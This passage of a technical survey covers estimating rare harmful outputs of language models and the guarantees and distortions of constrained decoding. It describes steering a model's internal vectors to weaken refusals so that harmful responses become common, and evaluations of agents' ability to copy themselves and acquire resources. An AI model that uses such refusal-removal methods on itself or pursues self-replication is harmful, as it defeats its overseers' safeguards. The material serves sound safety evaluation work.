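Mistakes by the judge could explain some of this increase. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, a request that never produces a harmful response has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful label in 10,000 samples. A sampling test can't measure probabilities much smaller than its judge's error rate.

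Even 10,000 samples give imprecise estimates of small probabilities. If ten of the responses are harmful, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of harm is 0.0005 to 0.0018. If only one is harmful, the interval is 0.0000025 to 0.00056, and its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling makes rare responses common and then corrects for having done so. Let P be the served model's distribution over responses and Q the distribution of a second model, the proposal, which violates the property more often. Let h(y) be 1 if response y is a violation and 0 otherwise. The violation probability is

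Σ P(y) × h(y) = Σ Q(y) × (P(y)/Q(y)) × h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from Q, so a developer can estimate it by sampling from Q, giving each violation the weight P(y)/Q(y) and every other response zero, and taking the mean. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true value on average, if Q can produce every violation that P can.

In the two-token model, if the proposal samples A and B with probability 0.5 each and keeps the model's probabilities for the second token, it produces AX with probability 0.005 and BX with probability 0.45. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for AX and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for BX, so the weighted average is 0.005 × 1.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.099, which matches the true violation probability. The variance per sample falls from 0.089 to 0.024, so the same accuracy takes less than a third as many samples.

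The best proposal is the served model's conditional distribution over violating responses. Every weight would then equal the violation probability, so one sample would give it exactly. But sampling from that distribution is usually as hard as estimating the violation probability in the first place.

A response's weight is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the models compound. Suppose that the served model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, while the proposal gives them probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The average squared factor is then 1.0101 at each step. To see the cost of this mismatch alone, take a property that every response has, so the true probability is 1:

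| Length | Average squared weight | Samples needed for a standard error of 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2.7 | 170 |
| 500 tokens | 152 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

The weights also become very uneven. At 500 tokens, a typical response has a weight of about 0.08, and rare responses with huge weights keep the average at 1. A small sample usually misses these rare responses, so the estimate is usually too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

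Angell and colleagues build proposals with three settings that limit this growth:

1. **Steering.** They find the direction in the network's internal vectors that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and remove part of it during generation. This weakens refusals. Stronger steering produces more harm but moves the proposal further from the served model.
2. **Mixing.** At each step they blend the steered model's next-token distribution with the served model's. If the served model has a share α, no token's factor can exceed 1/α. With α = 0.5, however, the limit for 100 tokens is still 2^100.
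3. **Switching.** After a chosen number of tokens, the served model writes the rest. Every later factor is exactly 1, so only the opening adds variance. This suits chat models whose safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens.

The method uses one proposal for all requests, with settings chosen on a tenth of them. Estimates from 1,000 steered responses mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and across the tests the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. On leading questions that invite flattery or made-up facts, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviour.

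The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harm, so it doesn't check the smallest estimates. One of these is 5 × 10^(−12), for Phi-4 on a request about belittling people for their gender. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate for the same request is exactly zero, but its estimate for a reworded version is 0.14. A zero estimate shows only that the judge found nothing harmful among the steered responses.

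The weighted estimate is unbiased and never negative, so it exceeds 20 times the true violation probability with probability at most 1 in 20. A twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid lower limit at 95 per cent confidence. The weighted samples give no matching upper limit, because the proposal may almost never produce some kinds of violation that the served model does produce. A developer can get an upper limit by drawing half of the responses from the served model, which caps each weight at 2. For violations that the proposal misses, this limit is no better than the one from ordinary sampling with that half alone.

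### Discarding and copying unfinished responses

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the weights during generation instead of at the end. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply it to a fixed prompt, so the randomness is again over samples. The method works as follows:

1. Start K responses and add one token to each.
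2. Give each unfinished response a weight for its latest token.
3. Draw K responses with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Promising ones get copied and unpromising ones disappear.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete, then multiply together the average weights from all the steps.

The product is an unbiased estimate of the violation probability as long as the proposal can generate every violation. Copying and discarding keeps the sample from filling up with responses that have negligible weight.

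If the oracle only labels finished responses, the early steps need another signal. A twist function provides one by predicting, from an unfinished text, how likely the finished response is to be a violation. In the two-token model, the perfect twist is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. Weighting the first token by probability times twist gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B, so the method chooses B with probability 10/11. If it then always writes X, every run returns exactly 0.009 + 0.09 = 0.099. If the twist is instead the same for every prefix and the proposal is the served model, the weights are all equal until the last token, so copying does not help.

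Computing perfect twists would require knowing the answer in advance, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate them. An inaccurate twist leaves the estimate unbiased but increases its variance. They measure quality by the KL divergence between the method's output and the target distribution, and they bound this divergence using upper and lower estimates of the log violation probability. They report that the method works well for sampling undesirable text from a pretrained model, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment, and filling in missing text.

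The upper estimate needs at least one exact sample from the target distribution. For an event with probability one in a million, getting one by ordinary sampling takes about a million responses. The upper and lower estimates are bounds only on average over runs, so in a single run the upper estimate can fall below the true value, or the lower estimate above it.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

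If a response has to pass through several stages before a violation, the probability of the violation is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage once it has passed the earlier ones. Each of these probabilities is larger, so it takes fewer samples to measure. For example, if a response passes each of four stages one time in ten, the overall probability is one in 10,000.

Phuong and colleagues (2024) used this idea, under the name "milestone method", to test whether AI agents could copy themselves and acquire resources. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes one of their tasks, which has four milestones. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each milestone, starting from a prepared state. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed all forty runs, and the reported upper bound on the probability of success in one complete attempt was below one in 2,700. Getting a similar bound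 from complete attempts alone would take about 10,000 failures.

The bound is Bayesian. It starts from uniform, independent priors for the four probabilities and reports a quantile of the posterior. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* points out that, unlike a confidence limit, this doesn't limit how often the procedure would be wrong for a given agent.

The method also assumes that a prepared state resembles one the agent would reach by itself. Højmark and colleagues (2024) compared milestone estimates with success rates from complete attempts and found that the estimates can be too low. This can happen when a violation skips a milestone. In the two-token model, taking B as the milestone for X gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which leaves out the 0.009 probability of reaching X through A.

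### Rare outputs over random prompts

A violation can be rare because few responses to a prompt contain it, or because few prompts lead to it. The 3/n rule applies to the average violation rate over prompts and responses if we draw one response to each of 300 random prompts, but not if we draw 100 responses to each of three prompts. If one prompt in 100 always leads to a violation, the probability of drawing no such prompt is 0.05 with 300 random prompts and 0.97 with three.

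*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a random prompt makes a fixed target token the model's most probable next token. The model generates a single token greedily, so the prompt is the only source of randomness. The prompts come from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words, in which every token is independent of the others.

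The models have one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each on 4.3 billion prompts per distribution to get reference probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). The estimation methods could then use only 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find the target even once in most cases. They compared four methods:

- One form of importance sampling raises the probability of individual prompt tokens that increase the target's logit on average.
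- A second form takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time, so it can use combinations of tokens.
- Quadratic logit decomposition splits the network's final internal vector for each prompt into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial vectors from n model calls, but treats the two parts as independent.
- The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and reads off the tail.

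Both forms of importance sampling were more accurate than the decomposition. The bell curve was barely more accurate than a constant estimate. The random walk did best on larger models, where combinations of tokens matter more.

Importance sampling still has to find a prompt that produces the target, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash value, but the probability of that value is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Methods that extrapolate from internal vectors could in principle work in such cases, but they depend on assumptions that may be wrong.

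They scored each method's estimates with the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite when q is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero, so they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Those probabilities would not be available in practice.

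*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this with a score that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalise estimates that are too low. The score is proper, meaning that a forecaster can't expect to do better by reporting a number other than their honest estimate.

They also propose a new estimator that splits the event into levels. It starts with a population of internal vectors and keeps those in which the target token comes closest to being chosen. It then copies these, moves the copies at random within the allowed region, and raises the threshold for the next level. If each level keeps half of the vectors, about 30 levels are enough to estimate a probability of 10^(−9).

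On the same prompts and tiny models, the ranking of the methods depended on how errors were penalized. When the penalty was about the same in both directions, the new estimator was the most accurate on the one- and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When the penalty was much larger for low estimates, the decomposition did better because its estimates tend to be too high.

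The new estimator samples from a distribution fitted to the internal vectors of ordinary prompts. This distribution may have the wrong tail, and some of the sampled vectors may not correspond to any text. The reference values are uncertain too, because an event with probability 10^(−9) occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts. Parulekar and Liu state that their method gives empirical estimates and doesn't certify safety.

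### From a test set to deployment

A service that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produces one harmful response a day on average and at least one on 63 per cent of days. But the risk usually differs from query to query. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to get around refusals, the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.3 × 10^(−7) to 0.28.

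Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict from a small test how risky the worst query in a large deployment will be. A query's risk is the probability that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour. They need this probability for each test query, and they then study how it varies over random queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n.

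The test set provides no direct evidence about risks higher than the largest it contains, so the forecast has to extrapolate the tail of the risk distribution. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, describes the shapes that such tails usually take.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a risk of 0.0001. If queries become ten times rarer for each tenfold increase in risk, the worst of a million queries will have a risk of around 0.1. If they become 100 times rarer, its risk will be around 0.003. The forecast depends on this rate, which we estimate from only a handful of the riskiest test queries.

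Measuring the risk of each query by sampling takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues use the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes a single calculation. That probability can be far below the total probability of all harmful responses. Angell and colleagues use their importance-sampling estimates instead. In a test on 7,725 reworded requests, estimates from 30 per cent of them reliably forecast the worst-case risk among the other 70 per cent.

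Forecasting for a real deployment would be harder than this test. The larger set had only a little over twice as many queries as the smaller one, and if rewordings were assigned to the sets individually, versions of the same request probably appeared in both. The forecast also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which stops being true when users search for prompts that produce violations.

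## Constrained decoding and what it guarantees

For some rules, constrained decoding gives a much stronger guarantee than sampling does. If a program can work out at every step which next tokens would break the rule, the decoder can give those tokens probability zero. A violating response then has probability zero for every prompt, and proving this doesn't require analysing the network. Developers mostly use constrained decoding for text that other software reads, such as JSON, database queries and calls to software tools.

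### From a rule to a mask

The rule has to define an exact set of strings, which computer scientists call a formal language. Take non-empty lists of single digits in square brackets, such as `[4]` or `[4,7,1]`. The regular expression `\[[0-9](,[0-9])*\]` describes this set. Its star lets the part in round brackets repeat any number of times, including zero. A decoder enforces the rule as follows:

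1. Compile the expression into a finite automaton. As *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) defines it, this machine has a finite set of states, an alphabet, a function that gives the next state for each state and character, a start state and a set of accepting states. A string satisfies the rule if reading it takes the machine from the start state to an accepting one.
2. After each token, move the automaton along the token's characters, so that its state always reflects the text so far.
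3. For every token in the vocabulary, find the state it would lead to. Keep the token if the automaton could still reach an accepting state from there. Keep the end-of-sequence token only if the current state is accepting.
4. Set the probability of every other token to zero. This step is called masking.
5. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum and sample.

The list needs four states:

| State | Text so far | Possible next characters |
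|---|---|---|
| Start | Empty | `[` |
| Digit needed | Ends in `[` or `,` | Any digit |
| Digit written | Ends in a digit | `,` or `]` |
| Closed (accepting) | Ends in `]` | None |

Suppose the text so far is `[4`, and the network returns these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Move of the automaton | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | 0.30 | To "digit needed" | 0.50 |
| `]` | 0.20 | To "closed" | 0.33 |
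| `,7` | 0.10 | To "digit needed", then to "digit written" | 0.17 |
| `,]` | 0.05 | No move for `]` after the comma | 0 |
| `2` | 0.25 | No move | 0 |
| End of sequence | 0.10 | State is not accepting | 0 |

The token `,7` spans two grammar symbols, a comma and a digit. Such tokens are common because tokenisers are built for ordinary text. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) describes tokenisation as ambiguous and misaligned with the grammar. It is ambiguous because a model can write the same text as `,7` or as `,` followed by `7`. A decoder that accepted only tokens equal to one grammar symbol would wrongly block `,7`. If it checked only the first symbol of each token, it would wrongly allow `,]`. Running every character of each token through the automaton avoids both mistakes.

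Testing every token in a 150,000-token vocabulary at each step would be slow. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes building an index in advance that lists the permitted tokens for each state. Constraints can even save time. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) timed several engines, the programs that compile rules and compute masks. On schemas for function calls, an 8-billion-parameter model took a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints and 6.4 with the engine Guidance, which skips forward passes for some of the text that the rule already determines. With another engine, Outlines, it took 30.3 milliseconds per token, after 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

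Compilation time matters most when the rule changes often. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) gives the example of program synthesis, where each problem can have its own grammar.

### Nested structures

A finite automaton can't match brackets nested to an unlimited depth, because it has a fixed number of states. Context-free grammars can describe such text, since their rules can refer to themselves. A decoder tracks the nesting with a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. The automaton adds a record to the stack when a structure opens and removes it when the structure closes.

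*DConstrain* (Cao, Ma et al., 2026) gives the example of the token `}}`, which closes two JSON objects at once. After the first brace, the automaton pops the outer object's record from the stack. The second brace is valid if that object has all its required fields. Otherwise, the decoder has to mask the whole token.

Fields that can appear in any order make automata very large. An automaton needs a separate state for each set of fields already written, because each set leaves different fields to write. With k required fields, that means at least 2^k states, or more than a million for 20 fields. Some decoders avoid this by fixing the order of the fields, which rules out valid responses. Cao and colleagues instead store the list of written fields in memory during generation. They work with diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once. On a function-calling benchmark, allowing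 any order raised one model's accuracy from 37 to 82 per cent.

### The guarantee and its proof

For every prompt, every set of network weights and every temperature, each response that ends with the end-of-sequence token satisfies the rule. The proof is short:

1. By the chain rule, the probability of a finished response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The last factor belongs to the end-of-sequence token.
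2. The mask sets that factor to zero unless the text satisfies the rule.
3. The product for a violating response therefore contains a zero, so the response has probability zero.

Constrained decoding rules out an invalid response by masking at least one of its tokens, which sets that token's probability to zero. The probability of the whole response is then zero, whatever probabilities the network gives the other tokens. Proving this requires reasoning only about the mask, whereas a proof about logits would have to cover every prefix the model could write. The guarantee applies only to systems that run the mask, and masking also changes how often the model gives each valid response.

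The argument uses only the mask on the end-of-sequence token. The masks on the other tokens keep the decoder from reaching a dead end, where no permitted token remains. If the current prefix has a valid completion, the next token of that completion passes the check. Softmax gives that token a positive probability, so the decoder has something to sample. Any token that passes the check leaves a prefix with a valid completion, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

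In PCTL, this proves P≥1 [G (finished → valid)] but not the stronger P≥1 [F (finished ∧ valid)], because a response may never end.

### Dead ends

In the preprint *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) treat prompting, temperature, truncation and masking as mathematical operations that developers can chain together, and work out what the resulting model can produce. A run can end with a response, reach a dead end or continue forever, and the probabilities of these outcomes add up to one. The guarantee covers only the runs that end with a response.

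Dead ends occur when the decoder doesn't check that a prefix has a valid completion. Suppose the digits in a list must add up to 10, but the decoder checks only the format. After `[4,9` the total is 13, and no further digits can bring it down to 10. An automaton that also tracked the total would have masked the 9.

Truncation can create dead ends even when every prefix has a valid completion. Iturbide and colleagues asked GPT-2 for a number between 0 and 1, written as `0.` and then digits. The decoder kept the 200 most probable tokens, then applied the mask. After `0.7`, none of those 200 tokens was a digit or the end-of-sequence token, so the run could not continue. Runs reached a dead end with probability 0.434. The remaining runs could produce only 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5.

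Masking first and truncating afterwards avoids this problem, because top-k then always keeps at least one permitted token. Iturbide and colleagues propose a different fix for decoders that truncate first. When their procedure reaches a dead end, it goes back one token, permanently masks the token that led there and samples again. If the earlier prefix now has no tokens left, it goes back further. They prove that this never removes a response the decoder could already produce. In a similar GPT-2 test that kept 310 tokens, the probability of a dead end fell towards zero as they repeated the procedure.

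### Length caps and loops

A prefix may have valid completions that all exceed the token cap. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) ran four engines on 100 JSON tasks with three models and a cap of 120 tokens. Depending on the engine and model, 88 to 96 per cent of the outputs were valid JSON. In *TruncProof*, Kato and Tarashima (2026) set a much tighter cap of 1.1 times the length of the reference answer. Existing engines produced valid JSON in only 1 to 36 per cent of cases under this cap, mainly because the models used tokens on optional white space.

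Both papers solve this by changing the check. The decoder keeps a token only if some valid completion fits within the remaining tokens. Suppose the text is `[4` and two tokens remain:

- `]` completes the list, so the decoder keeps it.
- `,7` leaves one token, which is enough for `]`, so the decoder keeps it.
- `,` leaves one token, but the list still needs a digit and a bracket. The decoder masks it, unless the vocabulary has a token such as `7]`.

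To do this quickly, the decoder needs to know the smallest number of tokens that can complete the text from each state. An overestimate only makes the decoder mask some usable tokens, but an underestimate can let through a response that won't finish in time. Collura and colleagues compute these numbers in advance, which took 0.3 seconds on average for a JSON schema but 3 hours and 40 minutes for SQL with up to three nested queries.

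With this check, all the outputs in both studies were valid JSON, but under the tight cap many had the wrong content. With greedy decoding, only 21 per cent of one model's outputs and 2 per cent of the other's matched the reference data exactly. Kato and Tarashima raised these figures to 58 and 41 per cent with a tree search that tries many continuations, but the search took 11 to 20 times as long per token.

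A higher cap doesn't help if the response never closes. Suppose the network returns the same probabilities after every digit of the list. Greedy decoding then always picks the comma, which has probability 0.50 after masking, and the list grows until it reaches the cap. Sampling closes the list with probability one third after each digit, so it eventually stops. A rule that limits the number of items guarantees that the list ends under any decoder.

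Collura and colleagues report that when they raised the cap from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the share of outputs that matched the required schema stayed between 79 and 93 per cent for existing methods. They attribute the failures to decoders that keep opening nested structures without any signal to close them, but this can't be the whole explanation. With the SynCode engine, at least 99 per cent of outputs were valid JSON, but only 79 to 92 per cent matched the schema. An output that never closes isn't valid JSON, so most of the outputs that failed to match the schema were complete but had the wrong fields or types. SynCode probably enforced a looser rule than the schema.

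### Errors in the engine

The guarantee applies to the rule that the engine compiles, which may differ from the one the developer wrote. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) states the exact condition, which is that every string the automaton accepts must belong to the intended language. Geng and colleagues call an engine under-constrained if it permits invalid outputs, which breaks the guarantee, and over-constrained if it blocks valid ones, which does not.

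JSON Schema is the standard language for specifying the fields and types of JSON data, and engines differ in which of its features they support. Geng and colleagues tested four open-source engines on the official test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in 3 categories and permitted invalid JSON in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories and permitted invalid JSON in one. Failing to compile is safer because the developer learns about the problem before the model generates anything.

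They also tested schemas from real software, generating one greedy response for each. The open-source engines used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and OpenAI's service used its own model, so their results aren't directly comparable. The hard schemas have 100 to 500 fields each.

| Engine | Function calls: schemas accepted | Function calls: valid outputs | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: valid outputs |
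|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

Some of the gap between accepted schemas and valid outputs comes from a 40-second time limit, especially for Outlines. OpenAI's service accepted few of the hard schemas, but its outputs for those were all valid.

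These figures are from January 2025, and engines have changed since. In October 2026, Cao and colleagues checked a newer version of XGrammar, in its strict mode, on 305 schemas that their own compiler had rejected. XGrammar accepted 298 of them. For 124 of those, a search found a complete JSON text that XGrammar permitted but the schema forbids, and a separate validator confirmed every case. For example, one schema requires an object, but XGrammar also permitted the bare number 0.

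The 305 schemas all combine requirements in ways that Cao and colleagues' own compiler couldn't handle, so the result isn't an overall error rate. It also doesn't measure how often a model would write the invalid texts. The search was limited, so XGrammar may permit invalid texts for more of the schemas than the search found. Cao and colleagues' compiler rejects 19 per cent of the 5,754 schemas in their benchmark.

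Developers can run an independent validator on every finished response and discard the failures. The guarantee then depends on the validator rather than the engine.

### How hard the completion check can be

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how much it helps to know whether a prefix has a valid completion. The paper calls a program that checks this a process verifier. In its simplest example, the model writes D random bits and the only valid response is all zeros. Sampling whole responses until one is valid takes D × 2^D model calls on average, or about 21 million for 20 bits. If a process verifier rejects each wrong bit as soon as it is drawn, the average falls to 2D calls, or 40. Masking takes only 20, because the decoder has the whole next-token distribution and can exclude the wrong bit before drawing.

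The completion check can itself be computationally hard. In another of their examples, each bit decides whether to include one number from a list, and the chosen numbers must add up to a target. Checking a finished response only requires adding the numbers, but finding a valid one is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard even if the model gives every string of bits a positive probability. A program with a process verifier could write a valid response using at most 2D checks, so a fast verifier would solve the knapsack problem quickly, and no known algorithm does that in every case. Regular and context-free rules are practical because efficient completion checks exist for them.

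Their other hardness result uses a model whose behaviour on long strings is hidden. A valid response has D bits with an even number of ones. The model picks every bit but the last at random, then chooses the last bit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret prefix. Botta and colleagues state that any algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) model calls on average to produce a valid response. Trying the prefixes in random order would take about half as many calls, but the number still doubles with every extra bit.

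A process verifier as they define it wouldn't help here, although they present this result as a case for verifiers. It accepts every unfinished prefix, because each one has a completion with an even number of ones. The problem is that the model gives the required last bit probability zero, as truncation did in the GPT-2 example. Softmax without truncation never gives a token probability zero.

### Which rules a decoder can enforce

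Any finite list of banned strings gives a regular rule. For instance, the privacy task that Wadhwa and colleagues used to test BEAVER forbids 3,294 email addresses. BEAVER had to search the continuation tree to bound the probability that one appears, while a mask would make that probability zero. The rule also causes no dead ends, because a text without a banned address can stop at any point. But the mask wouldn't block an address written with "at" in place of the @ sign.

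Regular expressions can describe number formats and dates, but JSON and the bracket structure of programming languages require context-free grammars. Context-free grammars can't check everything a compiler does, such as whether a program declares each variable before using it. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* therefore extends automata to track types, so the decoder accepts only well-typed programs. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) aims for scripts that always terminate and run without errors. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it terminates, so a decoder with this guarantee for a general programming language has to block some programs that would have worked.

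A valid format doesn't make the content right. `{"capital_of_France": "Lyon"}` is valid JSON, and a correctly formed database query can delete a company's records. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) acknowledges that its method could help someone generate valid but malicious tool calls. Iturbide and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for a positive integer and constrained its output to a number format. The output was a positive integer with probability 0.78 and a number with a decimal point with probability 0.22. A format that allowed only positive integers would fix this case, but no grammar separates true statements from false ones.

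No formal grammar defines harmful content, but a classifier's labels do define an exact set of acceptable responses. To guarantee that every finished response is in this set, a decoder would have to determine, for each candidate token, whether the classifier would accept at least one continuation. No known method does this efficiently when the classifier is a neural network. The check would also block few tokens, because a model can continue almost any sentence in a way that makes the whole response acceptable, such as by calling the claim a myth.

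A developer could instead run the classifier on each prefix and reject any token that triggers a flag. No response would then contain a flagged prefix, whatever the prompt, but the classifier would have to run at least once per token. An attacker could still look for harmful text that the classifier misses.

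## How constraints change the distribution of responses

Masking guarantees that every finished response satisfies the rule, but it also changes how often each valid response appears. The natural standard of comparison is the conditional distribution, which sets the probability of every invalid response to zero and rescales the model's probabilities for the valid ones. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) call this distribution the gold model and point out that it has the smallest KL divergence from the unaltered model of any distribution that never breaks the rule. Sampling from the gold model is much harder than masking.

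### Masking in the two-token model

Suppose responses in the two-token model have to end in X. Both A and B can be followed by X, so the mask removes nothing at the first step, and the decoder writes A with probability 0.9. At the second step the mask removes Y, so the decoder writes X with probability 1.

| Response | Unaltered model | Masking | Conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.091 |
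| AY | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| BX | 0.090 | 0.1 | 0.909 |
| BY | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |

The unaltered model writes BX ten times as often as AX, but masking makes AX nine times as common as BX. The mask only checks whether a prefix has some valid completion, and both A and B do. It doesn't account for how likely the model is to write X next, which is 1% after A and 90% after B.

Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the share of the probability that the mask keeps at each step. Renormalising divides each kept token's probability by that share, so a valid response y of n tokens gets probability

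P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

The conditional distribution instead divides the probability of every valid response by the same number, the total probability of all valid responses, which is 0.099 here. Masking therefore increases a response's probability most when the mask discards a lot of probability along the way. After A, the mask keeps 1 per cent of the probability, so AX becomes 100 times as likely as in the unaltered model. After B, it keeps 90 per cent, so BX becomes only 1.1 times as likely.

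This matters for properties that the rule doesn't cover. Under the conditional distribution, no response or set of responses becomes more than 1/0.099, or about 10, times as likely as before. Masking doesn't have this limit. If AX were a database query that deletes a table, masking would raise its probability from 0.009 to 0.9.

The distortion is small if the model usually satisfies the rule without masking. Masking and conditioning both give each valid response at least its original probability. If those original probabilities add up to 0.99, the masked and conditional distributions overlap by at least 0.99, so their total variation distance is at most 0.01.

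### How large the distortion gets in real models

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. When prompted for a binary string that ends with a 1, the model complied about 90 per cent of the time. When masking enforced a grammar that permits only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that start with 1, it complied just 30 per cent of the time.

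The model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and both are valid first digits. After a 0, the mask forces the other four digits to be 0 as well, however little probability the model assigns to them. Even if the model chose every digit uniformly at random, masking would produce 00000 half the time, compared with one time in 17 under the conditional distribution.

*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng et al., 2026) reports the total variation distance between the two distributions for Qwen3-8B. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. On strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep, it was 0.996, which means the two distributions barely overlap. The unaltered model writes a valid bracket string about once in ten million responses.

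Servers often combine masking with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the large model's distribution. Nie and colleagues prove that with masking added, the output follows the masked distribution, not the conditional distribution that users might expect. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the samples stayed within 0.007 of the masked distribution.

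### The exact rule

A decoder can sample from the conditional distribution one token at a time if it has the success probability s(u) of each prefix u. This is the probability that the unaltered model, continuing from u, produces a response that satisfies the rule. Let P(u) be the probability that the model's response starts with u.

Under the conditional distribution, the probability that token t follows u is the probability that a response starts with ut and succeeds, divided by the probability that it starts with u and succeeds:

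P(ut) × s(ut) / (P(u) × s(u)).

Since P(ut) = P(u) × P(t | u), the factor P(u) cancels. The next-token probability is therefore

P(t | u) × s(ut) / s(u).

The decoder multiplies each next-token probability by the success probability of the prefix extended with that token, then divides by the success probability of the current prefix. In the example, the success probability is 0.099 after the prompt, 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The decoder should write A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099 = 0.091 and B with probability 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.099 = 0.909.

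When the step probabilities are multiplied over a whole response, the success probability in each numerator cancels with the next step's denominator, so a valid response y has the correct probability, P(y) / s(prompt).

Masking amounts to replacing every positive success probability with 1. Nie and colleagues prove that a masked step is exact if and only if all permitted tokens have the same success probability.

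### Why success probabilities are hard to compute

The success probability of a prefix is a sum over all its possible continuations. For simpler models, such as those in which each token depends only on the previous one, dynamic programming can compute such sums by reusing partial results. Park and colleagues explain that this fails for a language model because the probability of the last token depends on every earlier token. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that even the probability of a fixed-length text ending in the word "love" requires a sum over everything that could come before that word.

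The grammar can also make the sum hard to compute. Nie and colleagues prove that for general context-free grammars the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. This holds even if the model draws every token independently of the others.

Small sets of valid strings are an exception. For JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings, Nie and colleagues computed the success probabilities from the full list of strings, and the distance from the conditional distribution fell to zero within numerical precision.

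Estimates can replace the exact values, but their errors must be small relative to those values. Suppose every estimate at one step is within δ of the exact value, and the permitted tokens have an average success probability of m under masking. The estimated next-token distribution is then within δ/(m − δ) of the exact one. If m = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the distance is at most 0.11. If m is one in ten million, as for the brackets, the bound is vacuous unless δ is less than one in twenty million.

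### Restarting until a response is valid

Rejection sampling does not require computing success probabilities. The decoder samples a complete response from the unaltered model, checks it against the rule, and starts again from the prompt if it fails. For any rule that can be checked, the accepted responses exactly follow the model's distribution conditioned on satisfying the rule.

Rejection sampling takes 1/s(prompt) tries on average, which is about ten in the two-token model and would be about ten million for the bracket strings. The decoder can abandon a try as soon as the prefix has no valid completion, which shortens failed tries without changing the distribution of accepted responses.

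Rejection sampling has to restart from the prompt after each rejection to sample from the model's distribution conditioned on validity. If it redraws only the offending token, it samples from the masked distribution. Botta and colleagues show that these distributions differ even when the check for whether a prefix can be completed is perfect. In their example, the model writes random bits, and a valid string has at least one 0. With three bits, redrawing single tokens produces 110 with probability 1/4 and the other six valid strings with probability 1/8 each. Restarting from the prompt gives all seven the same probability.

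### Learning from earlier samples

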